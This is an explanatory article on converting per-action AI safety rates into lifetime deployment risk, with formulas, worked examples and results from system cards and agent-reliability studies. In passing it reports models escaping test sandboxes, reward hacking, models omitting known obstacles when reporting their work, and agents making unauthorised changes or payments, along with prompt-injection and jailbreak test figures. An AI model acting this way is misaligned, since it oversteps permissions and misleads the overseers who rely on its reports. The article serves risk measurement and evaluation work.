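# What a per-action AI safety rate says about behaviour over a whole deployment

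## What does a per-action safety rate measure, and how does a deployment guarantee differ?

A per-action safety rate is the share of an AI system's actions that were unsafe in a test. Developers publish these rates in system cards, which report a model's test results at release, and outside bodies publish them as benchmark scores. The rates are often very small. MLCommons, the nonprofit behind the AILuminate safety benchmark for chatbots, gives its top grade, "Excellent", to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness in tests where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time on one hacking test, a failure rate of 0.07%.

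Unlike a per-action safety rate, a deployment guarantee bounds unsafe behaviour over a stated amount of use, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. A company deciding whether to let an agent run unattended for a year needs something like the guarantee, but it can usually look up only the rate.

A hypothetical agent does office work by calling tools that send emails, edit files and make payments. Before release, its developer ran it on 2,000 test cases and found 2 unsafe outputs, a rate of 0.1%. A customer then deploys the agent, which takes 200 actions a day, or 73,000 a year.

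### What went into the 0.1%

The calculation itself is a plain average. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of how agents work and how to evaluate them, writes the violation rate in this form. With n test cases, and q set to 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, the per-action unsafe rate p is

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = \frac{2}{2000} = 0.001$$

Almost everything of interest is hidden in what q counts and in how the cases got onto the list.

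An action is one scored unit of behaviour, such as a reply or a tool call. Each case in the invented test ends in a single tool call, so 2,000 cases are 2,000 actions. If each case were instead a session of 20 calls, and one bad call made the whole session unsafe, the same "2 in 2,000" would cover 40,000 calls. The rate of bad calls could then be as low as 0.005%.

Real system cards mix units in this way. In the Astra card, OpenAI scores the final response in its standard content tests, every assistant message in its simulated mental-health conversations, and whole agent runs in its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The card has two headline figures for indirect prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or email to hijack an agent). The model resisted OpenAI's own attacks in 99.79% of queries. On 1,810 attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance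 that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. The attacks differ as well as the units, so the 0.21% failure rate on OpenAI's attacks can't be converted into the 8.5% figure or meaningfully compared with it.

The rate also depends on the choice of evaluation set, the fixed collection of test cases. OpenAI built its main content tests around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Choosing hard cases raises the rate compared with ordinary use, while other choices lower it. The first full version of the *AILUMINATE* benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) is limited to one prompt and one response, which leaves out hazards that emerge over a long dialogue and the cumulative effects of repeated interaction. Without knowing how the 2,000 cases were picked, the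 customer cannot tell whether 0.1% is too high or too low for its own office.

The measured rate also depends on the grader, the person or model that labels each output safe or unsafe. AILuminate uses an ensemble of specialised language models, and people check a small percentage of the labels. When failures are this rare, the grader's mistakes can affect the rate as much as the agent's. A grader that wrongly flags one safe output in a thousand would flag about two of 2,000 outputs from a flawless agent. If a grader missed half of all unsafe outputs, it would count four failures as two.

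A correct label can also mislead when an agent avoids harm only because it is incapable. For example, an agent that cannot find the payment button will never pay the wrong person. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, warns against giving safety credit to systems that are "merely inert at risky moments". *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes reporting competence, restraint and resistance to attack separately, instead of combining them into one refusal score.

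Averaging loses information about how severe each failure is and how likely each query is to cause one. A leaked phone number and a deleted backup each add 1 to the count. Language models also pick their outputs partly at random, so each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when sampled on that query. If 2,000 queries are each run once, two failures could come from two queries that fail every time or from 200 queries that each fail one time in a hundred, and the developer would be looking for a very different bug in each case.

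Running each case many times helps with this, but it does not add new situations. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a Gray Swan test of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The test had 25 scenarios. One pass-or-fail run of each could only give multiples of 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or finer scoring. Either way, the rate covers 25 different situations.

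Finally, the rate applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the model version and the instructions, filters and monitors used with it. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that AILuminate can run on a bare model or on a system with moderation filters and other guardrails. The effect of such additions varies by model. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office tasks, written instructions on when to stop and ask the user cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, from 18.8% to 8.0%, but cut GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation.

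A product's name may not identify which configuration a safety rate applies to. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. When those safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A safety rate for the shared model therefore does not measure what a Fable user sees.

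### The rate and the guarantee side by side

Exposure, N, is the number of actions that a claim covers, over a stated period and a stated number of copies. For the invented agent, it is 73,000 for one copy over one year and 730,000 for ten copies. Real exposures are much larger than real tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries every day.

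Lifetime risk is the probability of at least one unsafe action during the stated exposure, which may last one afternoon or ten years. If failures are independent, a short formula links this risk to p. Expected failures are the average number of unsafe actions during the same exposure.

For the invented agent, the two claims might read as follows. The numbers in the guarantee are made up, and nothing in the test result supports them.

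| | Test rate | Deployment guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | On these 2,000 cases, the grader labelled 2 outputs unsafe. | Over the next 73,000 actions, the probability of any unsafe action is at most 5%. |
| Scope | A finite list of cases, already run | Everything the agent does within the exposure |
| Conditions | Whatever held during the test | This version, these safeguards, this customer's kind of work |
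| Confidence | None needed to report the count | 95% |

The guarantee contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. Even if the developer has measured everything correctly, the agent may have up to a 5% chance of failing during the year. The 95% is the confidence level of that bound. A lucky test can make the bound too low, but a method with 95% confidence produces a wrong bound at most one time in twenty.

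The claims also differ in what counts as evidence against them. If the agent deleted the customer's backups in its first week, "2 in 2,000" would still be true. The deletion would be evidence against the guarantee but would not disprove it, since the guarantee allowed for a 5% chance of a failure.

The strongest guarantee is that no unsafe action is possible under the stated conditions. Clean test runs cannot establish this. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking problems with tempting targets planted outside the assignment, and the model never attacked those targets. OpenAI still writes that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings. For a narrow class of actions, removing the agent's means of taking them works better. For example, an agent whose account has no permission to delete files will not delete any through that account, as long as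 the permission system works.

A weaker guarantee caps the probability of failure, as in the table. This bound on lifetime risk suits harms where one failure is too many, such as a large irreversible payment.

A guarantee that caps the number of failures, for example at 100 unsafe actions a year, is weaker still for most purposes, though it may be adequate for misfiled documents. It needs to state the probability of exceeding the cap, unless the cap applies only to the expected number of failures. In that case, a bad year can exceed the cap without making the claim false. A low probability of any failure during the deployment doesn't ensure a low expected number either, because an unlikely failure, once it starts, can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices.

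Bounds of this general type exist for some learning systems. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) presents Dejavu, a method for deciding when a control policy trained in simulation may take over in the real environment. Dejavu promotes the new policy only when an upper confidence bound on its expected cost, computed from real trajectories, is below a set limit. The bound stays valid however long the operator collects data. Dejavu also divides a fixed allowance for error among all future promotions, so the guarantee holds over an unlimited number of them.

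It limits an average cost, so it is closest to a cap on expected failures. It also assumes independent trajectories, a fixed distribution of starting states and an unchanging environment. The paper acknowledges that many continuously operating systems do not meet those conditions. A general-purpose office agent meets them even less well.

For such agents, developers tend to argue for safety in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claims include "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". This claim is about the system in use rather than its results on a list of tests, but "low" gives readers no number to hold the developer to.

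### What lies between the two claims

Getting from "2 in 2,000" to any of these guarantees takes four inferences, and each can fail on its own.

- From the sample to the true rate: an agent whose long-run rate on cases of this kind was twice as high, or half as high, could easily have produced the same two failures.
- From test conditions to use: the deployment distribution, meaning the mix of requests, users, tools and session lengths that the agent meets at work, may contain risks that safety-focused test tasks barely cover, as *Risky-Bench* (2026) argues, and a model with evaluation awareness, which recognises that it is in a test, may act differently outside one.
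- From one action to many: the total for the year depends on the conditional failure probability, the chance that the next action is unsafe given everything that has happened so far without a failure, and this need not stay at 0.1% through a long session.
- From today's system to later versions: the developer measured one configuration, and the customer may receive a new model, system prompt or filter several times before the year is out.

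### What the rate is good for on its face

Comparing models needs much less than this. If the cases, grader and setup stay fixed, many of the distortions affect both models in roughly the same way. Anthropic ran five Claude models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and counted how often each used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, so 3.1% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out during ordinary work, but the drop from 39% to 3.1% is still informative. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them on.

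Even a shared evaluation set can favour some models over others. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models did worse, which OpenAI says was to be expected. Evaluation awareness can also skew the result. Mythos 5.2 had the lowest escape rate of the five, but it belongs to a release whose outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. The ranking probably still has some value, since OpenAI reported in December 2026 that models with better scores on one such test also tended to do better in production.

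The same comparison between successive versions of a product can find regressions, meaning behaviour that got worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a recent example from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. It also found that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work.

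How well a rerun tests a fix depends on how often the original failures occurred. Suppose the developer of the office agent patches it and reruns the 2,000 cases, and the two queries that failed earlier now pass. If those queries failed every time before the patch, this is good evidence that the patch works on them. If each failed only one time in a hundred, both would almost certainly have passed the second run without a patch, and the developer would need several hundred runs of each to see a difference.

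## What does a small rate become when the action is repeated?

The office agent takes 73,000 actions a year, each with a small chance of being unsafe. Those chances are simple to combine if the rate is the same for every action and the actions are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Real agents' actions are often not independent, but suppose here that both conditions hold and that the agent's true rate is 0.1%.

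### From one action to a year

A single action is safe with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so two actions in a row are both safe with probability (1 − p)², and N actions are all safe with probability (1 − p)^N. The lifetime risk R is whatever remains:

$$R = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The chance that the agent completes its first day of 200 actions without an unsafe one is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one unsafe action. That chance reaches 50% at action 693, on the fourth day, and 95% at action 2,995, at the end of the fifteenth. On average, the first unsafe action comes after 1,000 actions, or five days. The average is later than the 50% point because a few copies of the agent go weeks without an unsafe action. Over a full year, the expected number of unsafe actions is 73, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the count would be between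 56 and 90. The chance of a year with no unsafe actions is about 2 in 10³².

The same arithmetic applies to other processes with many steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to success. An agent that gets each necessary step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 or more steps without an error. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) applies it to infrastructure faults during training. In one example, 0.1% of the tests run on a piece of generated code hit a fault, which is the same rate as the office agent's. The chance of at least one fault is then 3.0% with 30 tests and 13.9% with 150.

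If the rate changes during a run, the fixed p gives way to the conditional failure probability at each step t, also called the hazard and written λₜ:

$$R = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Whether real hazards stay constant is unsettled. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, found in 2025 that a constant hazard per minute of task length fitted agents' results well. But in 2026 he concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

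### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

The expected number of failures is Np, which closely approximates the lifetime risk when it is small. At Np = 0.01 the exact risk is 0.995%, and at Np = 0.1 it is 9.5%. The approximation becomes less accurate as Np grows, because the expected number of failures has no upper limit, while the risk cannot exceed 100%.

In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It equates the probability of at least one harmful output in a day with Np, the number of queries times the chance per query, which is 1. But Np is the average number of harmful outputs per day. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one is about 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful output,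 another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more.

The table shows the office agent's lifetime risk at several rates, with the expected number of failures in brackets. "~100%" means above 99.99%.

| Per-action unsafe rate | One copy, one day (200 actions) | One copy, one year (73,000) | 1,000 copies, one year (73 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 87% (2) | ~100% (730) | ~100% (730,000) |
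| 0.1% | 18% (0.2) | ~100% (73) | ~100% (73,000) |
| 0.01% | 2.0% (0.02) | 99.9% (7.3) | ~100% (7,300) |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.02% (0.0002) | 7.0% (0.073) | ~100% (73) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.002% (0.00002) | 0.73% (0.0073) | 99.9% (7.3) |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000002% (0.00000002) | 0.0007% (0.0000073) | 0.73% (0.0073) |

At these small rates, only the product of N and p matters, so the same values recur in different columns. A large improvement can barely change the lifetime risk. If a developer cuts the agent's rate of unsafe actions from 0.1% to 0.01%, each copy takes about 66 fewer unsafe actions a year, but its lifetime risk over that year only falls from practically 100% to 99.9%.

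### How low would the rate have to be?

Solving the formula for p gives the rate that a chosen level of risk requires:

$$p = 1-(1-R)^{1/N}$$

To keep the risk at 1% per copy per year with N = 73,000 actions, the per-action rate p has to be about 1.4 in 10 million. That is more than 7,000 times lower than the measured 0.1%, and a test of 2,000 cases is far too small to show a rate that low. If the rate stays at 0.1%, the risk reaches about 1% after ten actions, which the agent takes in a twentieth of a day.

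Dividing the allowed risk by the number of actions is cruder but gives almost the same answer. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and controlling AI risk over time, spreads a total failure probability evenly over all future steps and three components of risk. For the office agent, 1% divided by 73,000 is also about 1.4 in 10 million, or 4.6 in 100 million for each of three components.

Unlike the exact formula, division doesn't require failures to be independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, however they are related. So Np is an upper limit on lifetime risk even when failures cluster, as long as p is the right average for the deployment. An even split can be wasteful, though. An operator who knows that payments are riskier than calendar entries could give payments most of the risk allowance.

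### Which quantity suits which harm

The expected number of failures is the natural measure for harms that are frequent and repairable. If correcting a misfiled document costs $20, correcting 73 a year costs $1,460, which the customer can compare with what the agent saves. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should check its work before acting, applies the same calculation to single steps, multiplying the chance that an action is wrong by the consequence if it is. Expected losses add up across steps whether or not the errors are independent, so clustering does not change the yearly average, but it makes individual years less predictable.

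In the blog post *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, we care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. By that standard, misfiled documents are low-stakes only if someone notices and corrects the pattern reasonably quickly.

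Failures also differ in how much damage they do. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran agents repeatedly on simulated office systems and compared the database before and after each run. In one run, a Mistral model reassigned 189 customer cases that it should not have changed. The study counts this as one damaging run, the same as a run that spoiled a single record. An operator who wants to estimate the total harm also needs to count the affected records.

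When a harm cannot be undone, the chance of it happening at least once matters more than the yearly average. A company that would not survive an erroneous transfer of its cash reserves needs to know that an average of 0.07 such transfers a year means a 7% chance of ruin. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) includes this distinction in a single framework for choosing how to deploy a language model. It counts failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, as expected costs. For severe failures, such as a serious clinical error, it sets a hard limit on their probability that applies however much money a deployment would save.

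However, the RADE limit applies to each request. Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 per request would permit a 99.9% chance of at least one severe failure over the office agent's year. The operator would still have to calculate the limit from a tolerable lifetime risk.

Most actions are probably reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude judged that only 0.8% of these appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the office agent, it would take 584 irreversible actions a year. If those fail at the same 0.1% rate as its other actions, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake in a year is 44%.

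The 0.8% share of irreversible actions may be too low for an office agent. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls in the sample, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which an office agent might do often. With a share of 5%, the yearly risk would be 97%. The equal failure rate is also a guess, since an agent may make fewer mistakes with payments than with filing because it is more careful, or it may make more.

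Reducing N can work as well as reducing p. Keeping the risk of an irreversible mistake at 1% a year requires a rate of about 1.7 in 100,000 on those 584 actions, roughly 125 times higher than the rate required if the same limit applied to all 73,000. A person could also approve each of the 584, because there are fewer than two a day.

Neither Np nor the simple lifetime formula applies directly to harms that need several mistakes in sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives the chance that an agent completes a dangerous chain of k steps within B attempts. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance is roughly Bp^k. If the agent keeps its progress, it is roughly (Bp)^k/k!. For example, a fraudulent payment might need two errors by the office agent, first entering a wrong bank account in a supplier's record and then approving the invoice, each with a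 0.1% chance per attempt. Over 200 attempts, the chance of the payment is about 0.02% if the record resets after each attempt that doesn't advance the chain, and about 2% if the wrong account number stays in the record.

### One user, one operator, the whole fleet

The same agent can look safe to a user and unsafe to its developer. Suppose a much better version fails on 1 in a million actions and takes 200 actions a day. An employee who accounts for 10 of those daily actions has a 0.4% chance of experiencing a failure in a year. Her company, which runs one copy, has a 7% chance. The developer, with 1,000 copies in use, should expect 73 failures in the same year.

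The right number of actions to count, N, depends on who bears the harm. A mistaken payment mostly hurts the company that made it, so that company can reasonably count only its own 73,000 actions. If the harm could spread to everyone, as self-copying malware might, N should be the whole fleet's 73 million actions, because it hardly matters which copy of the AI starts it.

A limit that sounds acceptable for one copy can therefore be too loose for the fleet. If each of 1,000 independent copies has a 1% yearly risk of failure, the fleet will average about ten failures a year, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Keeping the yearly chance of any failure across the fleet to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1.4 in 10 billion per action.

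Aviation regulators consider the risk of failure across a whole fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on showing that aircraft systems meet the agency's safety rules. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, a wiki article about the guidance, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type.

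Users also differ in what they ask, and someone who repeats the same request does not face the average rate. Angell and colleagues gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful queries, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 random samples per query, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. The other 26% produced none, although a harmful answer would have been practically certain for every query if each sample had a 1.6% chance of being harmful. For a repeated request, the p in the formula has to be the probability that this particular request gets a harmful answer.

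On one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent had to wait for approval before making a change, and Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test run would have had an 84% chance of showing no damage. If a company ran the job weekly, the chance of damage at least once in a year would exceed 99.9%. Khurdi built the tasks to provoke damage, so the rate is a poor guide to how often damage would occur in ordinary office work.

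### Multiplying a measured rate by query volume

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) estimates how many failures to expect in deployment by measuring how often a model fails when it receives the same prompts many times, then multiplying that failure probability by the expected number of queries.

Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk. Five came from each of 18 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. Each model gave 9,000 answers, 100 per prompt, at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness. Another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. The unit is one answer to one prompt, without tools.

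Broadwater gives deployment figures for two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, under three definitions of failure. These are the expected failures per 100,000 queries:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Also answers that don't explicitly refuse a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
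| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the size of the gap depends on the definition. Gemma failed to refuse explicitly in 14.1% of answers and produced no gibberish, while GPT-OSS rarely failed to refuse but produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. An operator worried about dangerous instructions would use the first row. The last row, which Broadwater's headline comparison uses, counts malfunctions as well as dangerous answers.

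Broadwater contrasts these figures with a shallow test of three answers per prompt, in which the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, and concludes that shallow testing hides the difference. The contrast supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because asking more often makes an average less noisy but should not systematically lower it. On the study's own scale, which gives half a point to an answer that fails to refuse, the 9,000 generations average about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop from the shallow scores, so a difference in how the two phases were run or scored is a better guess than the number of answers per prompt.

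Multiplying the per-action failure rate by the number of actions gives the expected number of failures, as long as the rate is the correct average for those actions. This holds even if the actions aren't independent, although Broadwater describes the calculation as assuming independent queries. Independence matters for the chance of at least one failure and for how far the actual count may differ from the expected one.

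All 90 prompts come from risk categories, so the estimate for 100,000 queries applies only if those queries are of the same kind. If only one query in a thousand resembles the prompts, 100,000 ordinary queries include 100 risky ones, and the expected number of harmful answers from those risky queries falls to about 5 for Gemma and 1.3 for GPT-OSS. Assuming independent queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is then 99.6% for Gemma and 72% for GPT-OSS.

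*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) does the same conversion to expected events per million queries for errors of different severity. At the threshold it labels catastrophic, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Maverick have about 3,000 events per million, and the two worst models have between 53,000 and 63,000. At the highest threshold, Mistral Small 4 has 250 per million and the older Mistral Small 24B has 0. But these rates come from about 4,000 graded answers per model, so a single error at that threshold produces a rate of 250 per million. A model with a true rate of 100 per million would have about a two-in-three chance of showing no such error in 4,000 answers.

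## When do failures not behave like independent coin tosses?

The probability that the office agent gets through a year safely is the probability that its first action is safe, times the probability that its second is safe given that the first was, and so on up to action 73,000. This product is correct however the failures are related, so the general formula for lifetime risk, one minus the product of all the (1 − λₜ), holds even when failures are not independent. Using it requires the conditional failure probability λₜ at every action, including those late in a long session.

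### What a fresh start measures

The agent's developer started each of the 2,000 test cases from a clean state and scored one tool call, which estimates λ₁ averaged over the cases. None of the cases tested the agent under the conditions it faces by the 150th call of a working day, when it is reading a long record of its own earlier outputs, it has changed files that it will open again, and its instructions are far back in its input.

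Suppose a day's 200 calls form one session. If λₜ stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one unsafe action that day is 18%. If λₜ climbs steadily from 0.1% to 1% by the last call, the chance is 67%. If it falls steadily from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance is 10%. In all three scenarios, the developer would expect to find 2 failures in 2,000 test cases.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* how Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative or hostile in long conversations soon after its launch. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Such a limit keeps a system in the early part of a session, where short tests are most informative.

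Evaluators have to follow whole sessions to measure λₜ directly. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and records the step at which each first makes a "claim", the move that ends its episode. Its statistical model has a separate baseline for each step, so the estimated risk can rise or fall from step to step. The study has no data on what agents that reach step 20 without a claim would do at later steps.

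### The same 0.1% in two fleets

Even without knowing how failures are related, it is possible to put limits on lifetime risk. Let p be the overall chance that action t is unsafe, and suppose it is the same for every t. Then

$$p \le R \le \min(1, Np)$$

The lower limit holds because a copy that fails on its first action has failed at least once. A fleet reaches this limit if each copy fails either always or never. The upper limit is the sum of the chances of failure on each action. A fleet reaches it if no copy fails more than once, which is possible only when Np is at most 1.

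This p is the failure rate among all copies at action t, including those that have already failed, while λₜ is the rate among only those that have not yet failed. If λₜ were 0.1% at every action, the lifetime risk would be exactly the same as if failures were independent.

For the office agent's first day, the risk lies between 0.1% and 20%, and assuming independence gives 18%. That assumption can therefore understate the day's risk by only two percentage points, but it can overstate it by a factor of about 180. For the full year, the risk lies between 0.1% and 100%, so the limits are almost uninformative.

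Two fleets of 1,000 copies can have the same average failure rate but very different patterns of failure. In one fleet, every action has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe. In the other, 999 copies never fail and one always fails, perhaps because the accounting software in its office writes dates in an order that the agent misreads. For either fleet, 2,000 test cases drawn at random from all the offices would include 2 failures on average.

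After a year, practically every copy in the evenly risky fleet has failed at least once, compared with 0.1% of copies in the fleet with one bad copy. Both fleets average 73,000 unsafe actions in total, but the evenly risky fleet has about 73 per copy, while the other fleet has them all in one office. λₜ stays at 0.1% throughout for the evenly risky fleet. For the other fleet, it starts at 0.1% and drops to zero at the second action, because any copy that got the first one right is a good copy.

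The bad copy is much easier to deal with than the evenly risky fleet. A one-day trial in every office would find it, and repairing one date setting would remove all the failures. In the evenly risky fleet, 82% of copies would pass the same trial, and they would be no safer the next day than the copies that failed.

The difference depends on how long a copy stays in the same context. Suppose one context in a thousand always causes failure, and each copy draws a new context at random from time to time:

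| How long a context lasts | Contexts drawn in a year | Copies with at least one unsafe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole year | 1 | 0.1% |
| One day (200 actions) | 365 | 31% |
| 20 actions | 3,650 | 97% |
| One action | 73,000 | ~100% |

If the context changes at every action, each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a bad context, whatever happened before. The evenly risky fleet works the same way, so the two fleets no longer differ. Real offices are probably somewhere in between, because some of the context, such as the accounting software, stays the same for years, while new emails arrive all the time.

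### Running the same task again

Repeating a task shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks or occur at random. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and scored each task as a whole. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

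Their twelve metrics cover four areas:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether performance survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

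Outcome consistency is the metric that bears most directly on the two fleets. For T tasks, with p̂ₜ the share of the five runs of task t that succeeded, it is

$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs, the second agent's expected score is about 0.23, because a few runs often agree by luck.

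Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Even with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, the same task in the same setup can succeed on one run and fail on another.

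Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same project, describes a substantial gap between two success measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For the agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, both measures are 60%. For the agent with a 60% chance on every task, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare, severe violations.

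These results mostly concern task completion, and unsafe actions may follow a different pattern. The basic τ-bench test has 130 runs per model (26 tasks, repeated five times each), so it would probably miss a violation that occurs once in a thousand runs. The paper also does not estimate the probability of failure-free operation. According to the paper, that would require an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and AI agents currently have none of the three.

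### Do errors compound exponentially?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, argues that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his formula for an answer of n tokens, "assuming independence of errors":

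$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is almost never correct. LeCun concludes that such models cannot be made factual or non-toxic.

The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra and treats whether the assumptions hold for systems in use as an empirical question.

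Errors need not accumulate over a long output if a model can correct itself. Suppose that a model goes wrong on 0.1% of steps and, once wrong, has a 10% chance per step of repairing the mistake. In the long run, it will be free of unrepaired mistakes about 99% of the time, however long the output. A commenter in the forum discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argues that when models write out their reasoning before answering, the extra tokens make the final answer more likely to be correct, so error does not simply accumulate with length.

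This reply is weaker than it looks for lifetime risk, because a model cannot unsend a payment the way it can repair an arithmetic slip before giving its answer. Once an unsafe action occurs, the year contains at least one, whatever the agent does afterwards. Self-correction lowers lifetime risk only if the agent catches the mistake before acting, in which case it lowers λₜ. The assumption that λₜ stays constant matters more here.

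Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to whole tasks, using a constant-hazard model. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. If the hazard is the same in every minute of that working time, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents were not very good at recovering.

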